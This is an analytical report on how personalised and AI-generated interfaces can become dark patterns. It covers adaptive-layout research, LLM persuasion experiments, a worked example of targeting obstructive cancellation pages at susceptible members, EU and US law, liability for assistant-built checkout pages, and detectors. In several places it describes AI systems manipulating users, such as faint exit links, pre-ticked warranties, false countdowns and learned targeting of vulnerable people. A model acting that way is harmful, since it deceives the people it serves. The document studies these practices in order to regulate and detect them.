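Fitting an interface to one person can simply make it easier to use. In 2010 Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, in *Automatically Generating Personalized User Interfaces with Supple*, described a program that builds a separate version of an application's controls for each user. They designed SUPPLE for people whom standard software serves badly, such as those who cannot control a mouse precisely. It starts from a list of what the controls must do, such as setting a font size, and from tests of how well the person points, drags, scrolls and clicks. It then searches the possible layouts, of which there can be as many as 10^17, for the one with the lowest cost:

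cost = time to reach each control + time to operate it, summed over the actions the person is likely to take

In a test with 17 people, the 11 with motor impairments worked 28% faster on layouts fitted to their abilities than on standard ones, and the other six worked 18% faster. Across both groups, the error rate fell from 3.96% to 0.93%. One participant moved the mouse quickly but inaccurately and got large buttons with more scrolling. Another moved it slowly but accurately and got smaller buttons on a single page.

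SUPPLE searches for the interface that minimises the user's effort, but the same method can optimise "any measure of quality", as Gajos and colleagues put it. An operator could use it to minimise the chance that a particular member cancels. Tests that show how large a button must be for a user with unsteady hands would also show how small an exit link must be for that user to miss it.

### Websites that change to suit the visitor

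Hauser, Urban and colleagues (2009) fitted web pages to visitors to sell more in *Website Morphing*. They built an experimental site offering broadband from BT, the British telecoms company, and designed eight versions of it. They divided visitors into 16 thinking styles, using four either-or traits such as impulsive or deliberative. One version of the site compared plans on ten features and charted the prices. In another, visitors could listen to an adviser compare plans on only four features.

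The system infers a visitor's style from clicks, using Bayes' theorem:

new probability of a style ∝ old probability × chance that a person with that style would click this link

Suppose analytic visitors click on a comparison table 60% of the time and other visitors 30%. If the system starts with a 50% probability that a visitor is analytic, one click on the table raises it to 67%. After about ten clicks, the system switches to the version of the interface with the best predicted result for that visitor. Sometimes it picks a version with a slightly worse prediction because it has less data on that version and the result could improve the estimate. The system then uses each visitor's decision to buy or leave to update its estimates for later visitors.

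Hauser and colleagues reported that morphing, or fitting a website to each visitor's style, could raise sales by almost 20%, worth about $80 million to BT. They simulated 80,000 customers on an improved site that BT had not yet built, using a model calibrated on what 835 survey respondents said they would buy. About two-thirds of the gain came from choosing the single best version for everyone, which raised the share of simulated customers who bought broadband from 32.1% with random versions to 36.3%. Fitting the site to each visitor raised it further to 38.4%. When the researchers simulated the site they had actually built, fitting reached only 36.5%, because the site's links were too similar to reveal a visitor's style in ten clicks.

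When an impulsive visitor buys after seeing fewer details, the page may have been more convenient or the visitor may have missed the length of the contract, and the sale alone doesn't show which. *Morphing Banner Advertising* reported the first randomized field test of morphing, which covered 116,168 visitors to the technology site CNET, but the test changed the advertisements and not the layout of the site.

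### The hypernudge

Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, gave the name "hypernudge" to a nudge that continuously adjusts itself using personal data. A nudge is a feature of the setting that predictably changes what people choose while leaving all their options open, such as fruit placed in front of the cake. A speed hump is a fixed nudge, so it slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car. Google Maps is a hypernudge because it uses the car's position and live traffic to work out a new route whenever a driver ignores its advice.

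A generated cancellation page could combine three kinds of adjustment. The page can respond to what the member does, for instance by offering a discount when she hesitates. The operator can store her responses and use them elsewhere. The system can also change her page based on what it has learned from other members. Greene and Shmueli describe a patent that would go further by using people's nonconscious mouse movements to choose what they see next and hold more of their attention. Pandey suggests that systems could also detect users' moods and show sympathetic wording to frustrated people and urgent prompts to hesitant ones.

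Yeung objects that many nudges disrespect people by exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning, and doubts that asking for their consent solves the problem. But steering people with directions that update from their personal data is not manipulative in itself, since drivers use Google Maps because they want to arrive sooner. It matters more whether the system is pursuing the user's aim or somebody else's.

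Greene and Shmueli point out that when a system can alter each person's surroundings, nobody can reliably interpret that person's behaviour. For example, if a member misses a hidden exit link, the system may respond by showing her more pages like that one.

### How much tailoring adds to persuasion

Yeung argues that hypernudges are "extremely powerful" but does not measure their effect. The closest measurements come from experiments that tested how well language models persuade people with words.

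*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received facts about the participant, including age, education and politics. GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2% higher odds of increasing agreement with its side than a human opponent without them. GPT-4 without the facts had 21.9% higher odds, a difference that could be due to chance.

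Because of a calculation error, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew their original article's conclusion that personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive (*Author Correction*, 2026). GPT-4's odds of persuading someone were 48.7% higher with the facts than without them, but the margin of error ranged from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive than people, but not how much the facts contributed.

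A large study suggests that personalisation adds little to persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. Without personalisation, the conversations moved opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

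Other results are mixed. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage in tailoring GPT-4 messages to the reader. It offers one possible explanation, that the best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone. But *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence, including on how much they would pay. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies give everyone the same kind of message, so there is less evidence on tailoring than on persuasion in general.

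Experiments from 2026 do not settle whether personalisation makes manipulation stronger. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies, and personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of them. Appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a system that misjudges a user can be less persuasive than one that does not personalise at all. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, although personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

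The smallest study had the most striking result. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with these measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

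But the chatbot also received different instructions when it had the measurements. It had to infer the person's state and choose a tone to match, and it asked fewer questions. The firmer style may have persuaded people even if the chatbot misread their feelings. Wei and colleagues could have tested this by giving the chatbot the same instructions with somebody else's heart rate.

All these studies concern text or speech. Nobody appears to have tested whether fitting the layout or the order of steps to each person makes a dark pattern more effective. Fitting might matter more for interfaces than for arguments, because SUPPLE's users needed very different screens. People also differ in which designs affect them. Less educated people were more susceptible to mild dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, and *SusBench* (2025) cites a finding that false urgency increased purchases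 most among older shoppers.

Fitting the interface to each user makes a trick stronger only if different tricks work best on different people. If the same page retains every user best, the operator can show it to everyone. Fitting can still help the operator choose who sees the trick at all.

### A policy that looks fair on average

Suppose 10,000 members want to leave and open a cancellation page. On a clear page, 4% fail to cancel, by accident or because something distracts them. On an obstructive page, 60% of a susceptible group of 200 fail to cancel, as do 10% of the other members. One in ten people who see the obstructive page complains. The operator scores a policy by the number of extra members it keeps compared with the clear page, minus 1 for each complaint.

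| Policy | Give up, of 9,800 others | Give up, of 200 susceptible | Give up, overall | Complaints | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear page for everyone | 392 | 8 | 4.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Obstructive page for everyone | 980 | 120 | 11.0% | 1,000 | −300 |
| Obstructive page for the 200 only | 392 | 120 | 5.1% | 20 | +92 |

If every member has to see the same page, complaints about an obstructive page outweigh the gains, so the operator does best with a clear one. Once the system can choose a page for each member, the operator can gain from obstruction. About 95% of members still manage to leave and only 0.2% complain, so the overall figures look respectable, but most of the susceptible members fail to leave.

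The system does not need to be good at identifying these people. Showing the obstructive page to a susceptible member gains 0.46 points on average (0.56 for the better chance of keeping her, minus 0.10 for complaints). Showing it to anyone else loses 0.04. The page therefore pays whenever the probability *p* that a member is susceptible satisfies:

0.46*p* > 0.04(1 − *p*), or *p* > 8%

A few clicks could raise a member's probability of being susceptible from the 2% average to more than 8%. At that threshold, about 11 of every 12 people who saw the obstructive page would not be susceptible.

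These numbers are invented, but a model can learn to target particular users, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did when only 2% of its simulated users rewarded harmful replies. A heavier penalty for complaints would help, but it would have to exceed 5.6 points per complaint, and be higher still if susceptible people complained less often than everyone else. Small studies of personalised persuasion could easily miss such a policy, because they report average effects and the policy harms only one person in fifty.

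### Nobody to compare with

People often discover manipulation by comparing experiences. A member who cannot find how to cancel asks a friend, and if the friend cannot find it either, they conclude that the page is at fault. One of them posts a screenshot, and other members recognise the page.

Comparing experiences with a friend can mislead a member who struggled to cancel, if the friend was shown a clearer page. When the friend says that cancelling took a minute, the member concludes that she was careless. Even two different screenshots prove little, since a model may vary its pages by chance or for a good reason, such as to help a user with an unsteady hand. Returning to the page later is also less useful for detecting manipulation. On a fixed site, a countdown that restarts for the same offer is plainly false, but a generated page may show a different offer with a new countdown.

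Shops already show different customers different pages, and most customers never compare them. The public has relied on the few who do, such as journalists, researchers and unusually persistent customers. These people are probably more confident with websites than most customers and more likely to complain. A system that shows obstructive pages only to susceptible customers would therefore tend to show these people clear pages.

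Telling people that a page adapts to them does not show them what it would have looked like otherwise. Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensors halfway through the experiment. Afterwards, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but there was no clear evidence that the measurements had less effect on their opinions. The announcement always came at the same point, so people may have been tired by then. Participants also could not tell how a particular reply would have differed without the measurements. Wei and colleagues recommend letting users inspect the adaptation and offering a mode without the sensors. On a cancellation page, the equivalent would be a button that shows the member the standard version.

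## What does the law prohibit, and does it matter that nobody meant it?

Under the main consumer laws of the European Union and the United States, an authority can usually stop a business from misleading its customers without proving intent, so a dark pattern can still be illegal even if no designer chose it. Intent and knowledge matter more when the authority seeks a fine. The laws differ most in whom they bind, which causes problems when one company sells the product, another runs the assistant that draws the page, and a third built the model.

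| Law | Whom it binds | Is effect enough without intention? | Does it reach a generated cancellation page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any business dealing with consumers | Yes | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small ones | Yes | Rarely, because it gives way to consumer law |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Companies that supply or use an AI system | Probably | Only if the harm is significant |
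| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Any business with an online interface for consumers | Yes, on its wording | Yes |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses | Yes | Yes |
| California's privacy law | Larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data | Yes, if the effect is substantial | Only where it asks for privacy choices |

### Europe's general consumer law

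The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the broadest of the European laws now in force. It applies to any business that targets consumers in the EU, including businesses based elsewhere, and it covers conduct before, during and after a sale. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal that would replace the directive, describes it as a "general safety net".

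The Directive prohibits misleading statements and omissions, as well as aggressive practices such as harassment and undue influence. A blacklist names practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. A general clause prohibits any other conduct that falls below the standard of "professional diligence" and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Under Article 11, authorities can ban an unfair practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence.

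The EU's Court of Justice has applied the ban on misleading consumers strictly. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency advertised that customers could book certain hotels on certain dates only through the agency. The hotels had agreed to this in their contracts but broke the agreement. The court held that a statement that misleads consumers is unfair even if the business took all the care expected of it. In *UPC* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave a departing customer the wrong end date for the period his last bill covered. He timed his cancellation by that date and had to pay for extra days. The court treated this as a misleading practice although the error was unintentional and affected only one customer, who could have found the right date himself.

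After the *UPC* ruling, an operator of generated pages cannot defend itself by saying that the model made a slip or that nobody else saw the page. But the case concerned a false date, and a nearly invisible exit link contains no false statement. An authority would have to argue that the page hid information the member needed, or that the design was an aggressive practice. The Directive supports the second argument by listing "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to ending a contract among the signs of an aggressive practice. However, the practice must also significantly interfere with the consumer's freedom of choice, and a company would reply that the link was there for anyone who looked.

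Much then depends on which consumer is used as the standard. The Directive's average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (2024) the court accepted that such a person can still have cognitive biases, but it declined to treat the framing of an offer as unfair in itself. If a practice is likely to affect only an identifiable group whose age, infirmity or credulity makes them vulnerable, authorities judge it by its effect on that group, provided the business could have foreseen the effect. This rule might not protect the 200 susceptible members in the earlier example of a targeted cancellation page. A system could pick them out by a pattern of clicks with no obvious connection to age or infirmity, and the operator might never learn what they had in common.

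### A platform rule with a large exception

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, addresses the problem more directly. It prohibits providers of online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes dark patterns as practices that do this "either on purpose or in effect". A recital is not binding on its own, but Article 25 itself does not require intent.

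The rule binds few of the businesses that might generate a cancellation page, because it covers only online platforms. These store material for their users and spread it to the public at the users' request, as marketplaces and social networks do. A shop that sells only its own goods is not a platform, and the Act exempts small companies unless their platforms are very large. An assistant that composes a page for one person may also fall outside the rule, since it does not obviously spread anything to the public.

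Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers. The Directive applies to nearly everything a business does to sell to consumers, and the GDPR governs consent to the use of personal data. A cancellation page or a cookie banner therefore usually falls under one of those laws, even on a platform. Article 25 is left mostly with conduct that involves neither a sale nor consent to data use, such as a confusing form for reporting illegal posts.

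### The AI Act's threshold of harm

The AI Act's prohibition on manipulation has applied since February 2025. Fines for violating it have applied since August 2025 and can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act mainly concerned the rules for high-risk systems and did not change this prohibition.

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

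The word "purposefully" seems to bring back the requirement of intention that "or the effect" removes. An operator could argue that a system which drifted towards faint exit links had no purpose. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 reject this reading. Under them, the prohibition covers systems that picked up manipulative techniques from their training data or learned to exploit the human feedback used to train them. These are two of the main ways a generated page could become manipulative without a designer. Under Recital 29, nobody need have intended the harm either. However, courts do not have to follow the guidelines, and a defendant facing a fine of 7% of turnover would surely argue that "purposefully" requires intention.

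The requirement of significant harm excludes far more cases. A member who pays for three unwanted months of a streaming service has probably not lost enough money to meet it. The Act also counts harm to a group, so a lawyer might try adding up small losses across thousands of members, but it is unclear whether a court would accept this. Article 5(1)(b), which protects people whom a system exploits because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, has the same threshold. The law firm Goodwin observed in *Background* (2025) that both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act are narrow by design.

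### What European authorities have penalised

The fines so far concern screens that people designed. France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million at the end of 2021 because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. In 2023 the Irish authority fined TikTok €345 million, partly over pop-ups that steered children towards public accounts. The Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games €1.1 million in 2024 over its game Fortnite, where countdown timers in the shop gave children false deadlines.

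In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million on the social network X. One of the three breaches was the deceptive design of X's blue tick. The tick had formerly marked accounts whose owners the company had checked, but X began selling it, so users could mistake a paying account for a verified one. Two months earlier the Commission had preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in their forms for reporting illegal content.

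The Commission's more recent cases concern features that keep people on a service. In early November 2026, it criticised TikTok's recommendation system as harmful (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). It is also investigating Snapchat over features that encourage compulsive use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). A recommendation system is more like a page generator than a cookie banner is, because software decides what each person sees, but it chooses videos rather than producing a layout.

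These fines require fault even where the prohibition does not. The Commission can fine a large platform under the Digital Services Act only if the breach was intentional or negligent. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice read the same condition into the GDPR, but it also held that an authority need not show that the company's managers took part in the breach or even knew about it. An operator could therefore hardly avoid a fine by pointing out that no employee had seen a generated screen. The authority could also argue that setting a retention target and never checking the results was itself negligent.

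### The Digital Fairness Act

If existing law already covers so much, what would a new law add? In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights, accepts that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already. But she complains that regulators have had to establish unfairness case by case while the practices spread. Kitson (2026), in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, reports Commission figures that support her on the spread. The Commission found manipulative tactics on more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps, at an estimated cost to consumers of €10.3 billion a year.

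On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the 2005 Directive and apply directly in every member state. It is not yet law, because the European Parliament and national governments still have to negotiate it. Article 10 would forbid businesses to design, organise or operate online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would apply to every trader with an online interface, which would include ordinary shops.

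The test in Article 10 is an interface's likely effect. A defendant might still argue, as some philosophers do, that manipulation requires intent. But the Article also covers interfaces likely to "otherwise materially distort" consumers' economic behaviour, and a regulator could rely on those words when nobody planned the page. Because the Article covers operating an interface as well as designing one, it could also apply to a company that did not design a particular cancellation page but operates the interface in which it appeared.

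The proposal also adds a blacklist of designs that would be unlawful in all circumstances. According to Stanciuc, Euronews counted ten, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. A blacklist helps with generated pages because an inspector who finds a pre-ticked box does not have to show how it affected the one person who saw it. But it covers only designs that somebody has already described. A model can produce a variant that is not on the list, and the authority would then have to prove a likely effect under the general prohibition.

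The Commission could update the blacklist by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without a full new law. Critics disagree about whether this gives it too much power or too little. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether outright prohibitions are an "essential element", which the EU treaties reserve for the legislature. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, want the power to cover the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops. They also think the Act's title is misleading, since it would govern offline selling too.

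Article 29 would forbid any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the Act's new digital rules. Those rules would require a termination button for online subscriptions and cancellation in a few clicks. If a generated page included the button but put four offers and a questionnaire in front of it, the operator might claim to have followed the button rule, but Article 29 would still prohibit the design.

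In large cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. National authorities would keep their existing powers, under which the maximum fine in coordinated cross-border cases must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that companies from outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative there. The Act would apply 12 months after it entered into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for redesigning interfaces across the consumer internet. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments, give 2030 as the latest date by which the Act would fully bind.

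Some of the criticism applies directly to interfaces that adapt to their users. The proposal extends the definition of vulnerability beyond fixed traits such as age to include a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome this change. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can make anybody temporarily vulnerable, and that companies can infer such states from behaviour. A page generator that timed its output to one of these states might exploit a weakness well short of "grave".

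Knowledge requirements create a similar gap. The proposed ban on harmful personalised pricing would apply only if the business knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. A system can charge certain customers more because they tend to pay, without labelling them as vulnerable, and its operator might not know that they are. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the relevant article does not appear to contain it.

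The sharpest political dispute is about addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Businesses would have to let people switch off features that they designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. Foreseeability is a sensible test for a system that optimises, because it depends on what the operator should have expected, not on what it wanted. But the features would stay on by default. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, defended this by pointing out that many adults like features such as streaks in language apps. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the Act for the Greens in Parliament, predicted another "stupid cookie banner". Her prediction has some support, because an extra click reduced cookie refusals in Farronato and colleagues' experiment.

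It is also unclear how the proposed Act would fit with the Digital Services Act. Where the two overlap, the Digital Services Act takes precedence, according to Busch and colleagues. But the 2005 Directive takes precedence over Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, and the Commission's proposal would turn every reference to the Directive into a reference to the proposed Act. Read literally, these rules could mean that neither law applies to a dark pattern covered by both. A court would be unlikely to reach that conclusion, but a platform could spend years arguing about which authority had the right to act. Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law at Osnabrück, is more confident that the new rules fit the existing framework and sees them as closing gaps.

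Researchers had asked for a more general change. The DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026), written before the proposal, called for a blacklist of manipulative and addictive designs. The Commission largely adopted this for manipulative designs. The DSA Observatory also wanted the general clause to refer to "digital professional diligence", so that exploiting a customer's digital vulnerability would breach that standard, but the Commission kept the substance of the old clause. The Observatory's wording might have suited generated interfaces well, because a court could have asked whether a diligent operator would run a page generator without checking its output. A court can still ask this under the old standard, but with less guidance.

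### The United States and its test of knowledge

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, on a point that matters to the consumer's decision. It is unfair if it meets all of the following conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
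- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Neither test requires intent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the FTC Act, also treats a small harm to many people as substantial, so months of unwanted membership fees could meet its harm threshold more easily than the AI Act's. The company's best defence would probably be that members could have avoided the fees by looking harder for the way to cancel.

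The FTC can get an order to stop more easily than it can get money. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 alone. For subscriptions, it can use the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires sellers to disclose the terms before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Civil penalties under that law require that the company knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and prohibited.

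The FTC used both laws against Amazon. It alleged that the company had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and had deliberately made it hard to cancel, through a process that employees called "Iliad" after Homer's long epic. In September 2025, days into the trial, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement consisted of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. It also required Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

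The case shows why it could be harder to punish companies for generated pages. The FTC could argue that Amazon knew about unwanted sign-ups because it had internal documents in which staff discussed them. If a model composes the page, nobody may discuss where the exit link goes. The FTC would then have to infer knowledge from other records, such as the retention target, test results or many complaints from people who could not leave. An operator with few records would be better protected, although a judge might well find the lack of them suspicious.

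California law addresses unintended dark patterns more explicitly than any of these laws. Its privacy statute defines a dark pattern as an interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect" of impairing people's autonomy or choice, and consent obtained through one is invalid. Under the statute's regulations, the business's intent is a factor but not a decisive one. An interface can still be a dark pattern if the business did not intend the effect but knows of it and fails to correct it. Deliberate ignorance of the effect also counts against the business.

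These regulations would apply to the operator who set a target and avoided checking the screens the model generated. They would also apply to the copied cancellation page once someone had told the operator about it, but only if the page asked for a choice about personal data, because the statute does not govern purchases or cancellations as such. In 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because its website required two steps to refuse advertising cookies and one to accept them.

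India's 2023 guidelines, which bind platforms, sellers and advertisers, are worded differently, and that could change the result. They define dark patterns as practices "designed to mislead or trick" users. The phrase suggests purpose, so an operator could argue that a page without a designer was not designed to do anything. But the guidelines also list 13 specific patterns, and several of these do not require a purpose. "Basket sneaking", for instance, means adding items at checkout without the user's consent, which a model can do by mistake.

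### Who answers for a checkout page that an assistant composed?

Suppose a shopper in the EU asks an AI assistant to buy her a coffee machine. A merchant supplies the price, stock level and delivery times, and the assistant generates a checkout page. The page has a pre-ticked box for a €40 warranty, a faint link to continue without it and a five-minute countdown with no basis in the merchant's data. Nobody asked for any of these features. The assistant's provider rents its model from another company.

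The shopper can probably recover the €40 without settling who was at fault. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a business needs a customer's express consent to charge for extras. A pre-ticked box does not count as consent, so she can claim the money back. The Directive also requires the final button to make clear that pressing it creates an obligation to pay. If it does not, she is not bound by the order.

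An unclear order button can hurt a merchant that had no part in designing the page. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a German hotel sued a guest who had booked through Booking.com and never arrived. The site's final button read "complete booking", and the Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count in deciding whether it made the obligation to pay clear. The hotel had not written those words, but its claim to a cancellation fee depended on them. If a model writes new checkout wording for each customer, the merchant takes that risk with every sale.

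Fines and orders depend more on the relationship between the companies. If the merchant put the assistant on its own site, the merchant is responsible for the page under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and cannot blame the software for the false countdown. Authorities elsewhere have taken the same view of tools bought from suppliers. California's privacy agency fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178 in 2025 after its opt-out banner, supplied by another company, failed to work for 40 days. The agency rejected the argument that hiring a supplier shifted the duty. In Canada, a tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for everything on its website, which would cover a generated button even though that case concerned text.

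The assistant's provider may be liable alongside the merchant. The Directive's definition of a trader includes anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf, which covers a company that runs a merchant's checkout. An authority could therefore pursue both companies, and any contract between the provider and the merchant would only determine which of them bears the cost.

The merchant's position is much less clear when an independent assistant shops across many merchants for the user. The merchant may never see the page or even know that the assistant made one. Under the proposed Article 10, the assistant's provider would have designed and operated the interface, while the merchant would only have received the order. The merchant still benefits from the warranty sale, though, and an authority might argue that it should have checked how its goods were being sold. The proposal requires brands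 to ensure that influencers they use follow the rules, but summaries of it describe no similar duty for a merchant whose checkout is generated by an assistant.

An independent provider could argue that it only presents other companies' goods. In *RLvS* (2013), the Court of Justice declined to apply the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive to a newspaper publisher that had printed articles paid for by other businesses, because the articles did not promote the newspaper. A provider whose assistant writes the countdown, and which takes a commission on the warranty, is much closer to being a seller than that publisher was. The argument is stronger if the provider instead charges users a subscription, though a false countdown could still breach its duties towards those subscribers.

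The Digital Fairness Act would settle part of this question. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains the Act's rules for software that can enter into contracts for its user without human intervention. Article 26 would bind anyone who makes such software available to consumers, including retailers with their own assistants and independent services. On first use, the shopper would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only those that meet criteria she sets (such as a price above €100), or none. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the merchant, it would have to disclose this and ask her to confirm the purchase, whatever she had chosen.

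In the example, a commission on the warranty would trigger that duty. But the assistant would also generate the screen where she confirms, and that screen could have its own bright button and faint link. Article 29 should prohibit this if it undermines the disclosure. Even an honest confirmation screen may not help much, since the one in Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment had no measurable effect on people's mistakes. The definition also leaves a gap, because an assistant that can generate a checkout screen but cannot complete a purchase may not count as software that concludes contracts. Only the general rule in Article 10 would then apply.

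It is also unclear whom the assistant represents. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by Perplexity. On the evidence before it, the court held that, under a federal computer-crime law, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. William Fry's lawyers see the same premise in the Commission's proposal, which treats the agent as acting for the consumer. If so, a merchant might argue that the shopper's own agent generated the misleading page. The proposal's recitals make clear that people keep their consumer rights when they use an agent, but they do not settle which company has to pay. The US ruling does not settle this either, because it concerned access to computers.

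The model's developer is the hardest company to hold liable. It has no dealings with the shopper, and it did not design or operate this checkout in any ordinary sense, although a lawyer could try to stretch "designing" to cover training a model that ticks boxes unasked. The AI Act's prohibition covers companies that put an AI system on the market as well as those that use one. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds components such as a user interface, so the assistant's provider would usually be the first company held responsible. In any case, a €40 warranty would not meet the Act's threshold of significant harm.

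Product liability does not fill the gap. The EU's new directive on defective products treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purchase they did not want.

In principle, American law offers a better way to hold the developer liable. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company liable for an unfair practice because its website let people create cheques without checking that they owned the accounts. Fraudsters wrote the bad cheques, but the harm was a predictable result of how the company ran its service. A developer that knew its model often ticked boxes in advance, and sold it for building checkouts anyway, might be held liable on the same reasoning. However, the FTC has become less willing to bring such cases. In 2024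 it acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed false reviews, but in December 2025 it set aside that order.

Google and OpenAI each develop the model and run the assistant, so an authority would not have to separate the two roles for their own products. The developer's liability is mainly in question when a smaller company rents a model. The contract may make that company responsible for whatever the model produces, even though the developer is better placed to find out how often the model ticks boxes and to train it to stop.

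## How reliably can software recognise a dark pattern?

A detector is software that checks a screen or its code for dark patterns. Its accuracy is measured by sensitivity, the share of dark patterns it finds, and specificity, the share of clean screens it does not flag. On single pages, the best recent detectors score between about 80% and 95% on both. They do worse on patterns that unfold over several steps, and they cannot determine from a page alone whether the page's claims are true.

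### How detectors work

The simplest detectors apply fixed rules. DarkPatternDetector, from Pandey's preprint on emergent dark patterns, opens a page in an automated browser and measures it. It flags an element if its size multiplied by its colour contrast is more than two standard deviations above the page's average. It also flags tasks that take more than three extra clicks, and close buttons that are off the screen or less than 30% opaque. A trained classifier estimates the probability that a text is deceptive. The tool flags the text if that probability is at least 75% and the text is strongly negative or full of time-pressure words.

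Anyone can check a decision made by such rules, but the rules can miss dark patterns on simple pages. On a page with five or fewer elements, no element's size can be more than two standard deviations above the average, because one very large value also raises the standard deviation. If a cancellation page had only a heading, a list of benefits, a bright button and a grey link, the size rule would not flag the button, however large it was. The opacity rule could also miss the link, since pale grey text can be fully opaque.

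Two tools from 2023 combined rules with image recognition. UIGuard used neural networks to find the type and position of each element in a screenshot of an Android app, then checked the results against a table of rules. AidUI looked for visual cues and read the text, then analysed position, wording and colour. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns* that people have to rewrite such rules as the tricks change, and that a small change of wording can defeat the rules.

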